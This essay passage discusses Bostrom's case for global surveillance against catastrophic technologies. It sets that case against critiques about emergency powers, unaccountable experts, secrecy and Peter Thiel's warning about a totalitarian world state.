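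Global surveillance could be especially dangerous if it seemed to work. Suppose the world has three independent defences against a pandemic, each with a 10% chance of failing. All three fail together 0.1% of the time. If governments replaced them with a surveillance system that failed 1% of the time, the chance of having no working defence would be ten times higher, even though the new system was more reliable than any one of the old defences. Governments could avoid this by keeping the other defences, but after years without an attack, cutting vaccine stockpiles and empty hospital beds would look like an easy way to save money.

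### Emergency powers and unaccountable experts

Global control would most likely begin in an emergency. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, argues that governments should treat human-made existential threats as a matter of security, with humankind as what they protect. He rejects the usual national security framework because it could make the threats worse, for instance by encouraging rivals to arm. Hobson and Corry (2023), in a response also titled *Existential security*, ask in their subtitle whether this would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

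When leaders persuade people that their survival is at stake, they often accept measures they would otherwise reject, and those measures may outlast the danger. In February 1933 President Hindenburg signed an emergency decree suspending civil liberties in Germany, and it stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell. Egypt's state of emergency began after the assassination of President Sadat in 1981 and lasted until 2012. But India's emergency of 1975 ended after 21 months, when Indira Gandhi called an election and lost.

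An emergency over a black ball would be harder to end than any of these, because wars and epidemics end but knowledge of a simple method of mass destruction would remain. Unless someone found a defence, officials could truthfully say every year that the danger was as great as before. Automatic expiry dates on emergency powers might help by making officials justify each renewal, though a frightened parliament would probably keep renewing them.

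Ćirković says Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, because the measures Bostrom suggests increase totalitarian potential only in proportion to the threat. This is a fair defence of Bostrom's reasoning, since he never claims that a minor danger would justify the Panopticon. It is much less reassuring about governments, which would have to judge the threat correctly and scale the system back when the threat diminished. The people making both decisions would be the ones whose power depended on the system.

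Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp are more concerned with who describes the threat. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that the dominant approach to existential risk reflects the values of a small, unrepresentative group, relies on ambiguous definitions and favours dangerous remedies. They think governments could easily misuse this approach. They want scholars to study extinction separately from visions of an ideal technological future, and they want the public to have more influence over policy.

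Secrecy makes their objection stronger. If a danger is real, experts may be unable to publish the evidence without spreading the method, so the public has to trust them. Bostrom describes a similar dispute from 1979, when the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's author, Howard Morland, argued that the nuclear establishment escapes scrutiny when a few designated experts can declare subjects off-limits. Bostrom suggests that opponents of a ban on dangerous research might likewise argue that a government is dangerously unaccountable as long as it uses secret information to justify harsh measures.

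The public could not resolve a crisis by deliberation with only hours of warning, or safely examine instructions for a weapon. Citizens could, however, decide beforehand which powers an emergency would activate, who would have to confirm it and when the powers would lapse. They could also insist on seeing several independent assessments, with only the technical details removed. These measures don't guarantee good judgement, but they would reduce *b* while lowering *a* only slightly.

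### Peter Thiel's warning about a world state

The investor Peter Thiel argued in a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that people who discuss existential risk should include a totalitarian world state among the dangers. He thinks people usually propose some form of world government as the answer to nuclear weapons, climate change and AI, and that such a government would most likely gain power through fear of these dangers.

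Thiel presents this in Christian terms. He finds it unclear in older stories about the Antichrist how one man could take over the world. He answers that a modern Antichrist would talk constantly about the end of the world and promise "peace and safety", a biblical phrase. People would then agree to stop dangerous science and let a single authority monitor every computer.

Thiel's argument doesn't require his theology, and a permanent world tyranny is a real danger, which Bostrom has counted as one since 2002. But a fear can be correct even if a tyrant could exploit it. If someone could make a deadly virus at home, it would be just as dangerous whether or not politicians used the fear of it to win power. Thiel gives a reason to think that *b* is larger than it looks, but he doesn't estimate *a*.

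Douthat also pointed out that Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and armies, and that an aspiring world dictator might find its products very useful. Thiel replied that he did not think he was building tools for a dictator. Most people who build such tools could truthfully say the same, which is the problem Binney and Snowden described.

History also counts against the idea that fear easily leads to a world state. Even in 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the great powers could not agree on international control of the bomb. Fear has more often strengthened national governments, as it did when the United States began collecting telephone records after September 2001. A tyranny that grew in this way would at first control only one country, and it would have to conquer or absorb all the others to become the regime that Thiel fears.
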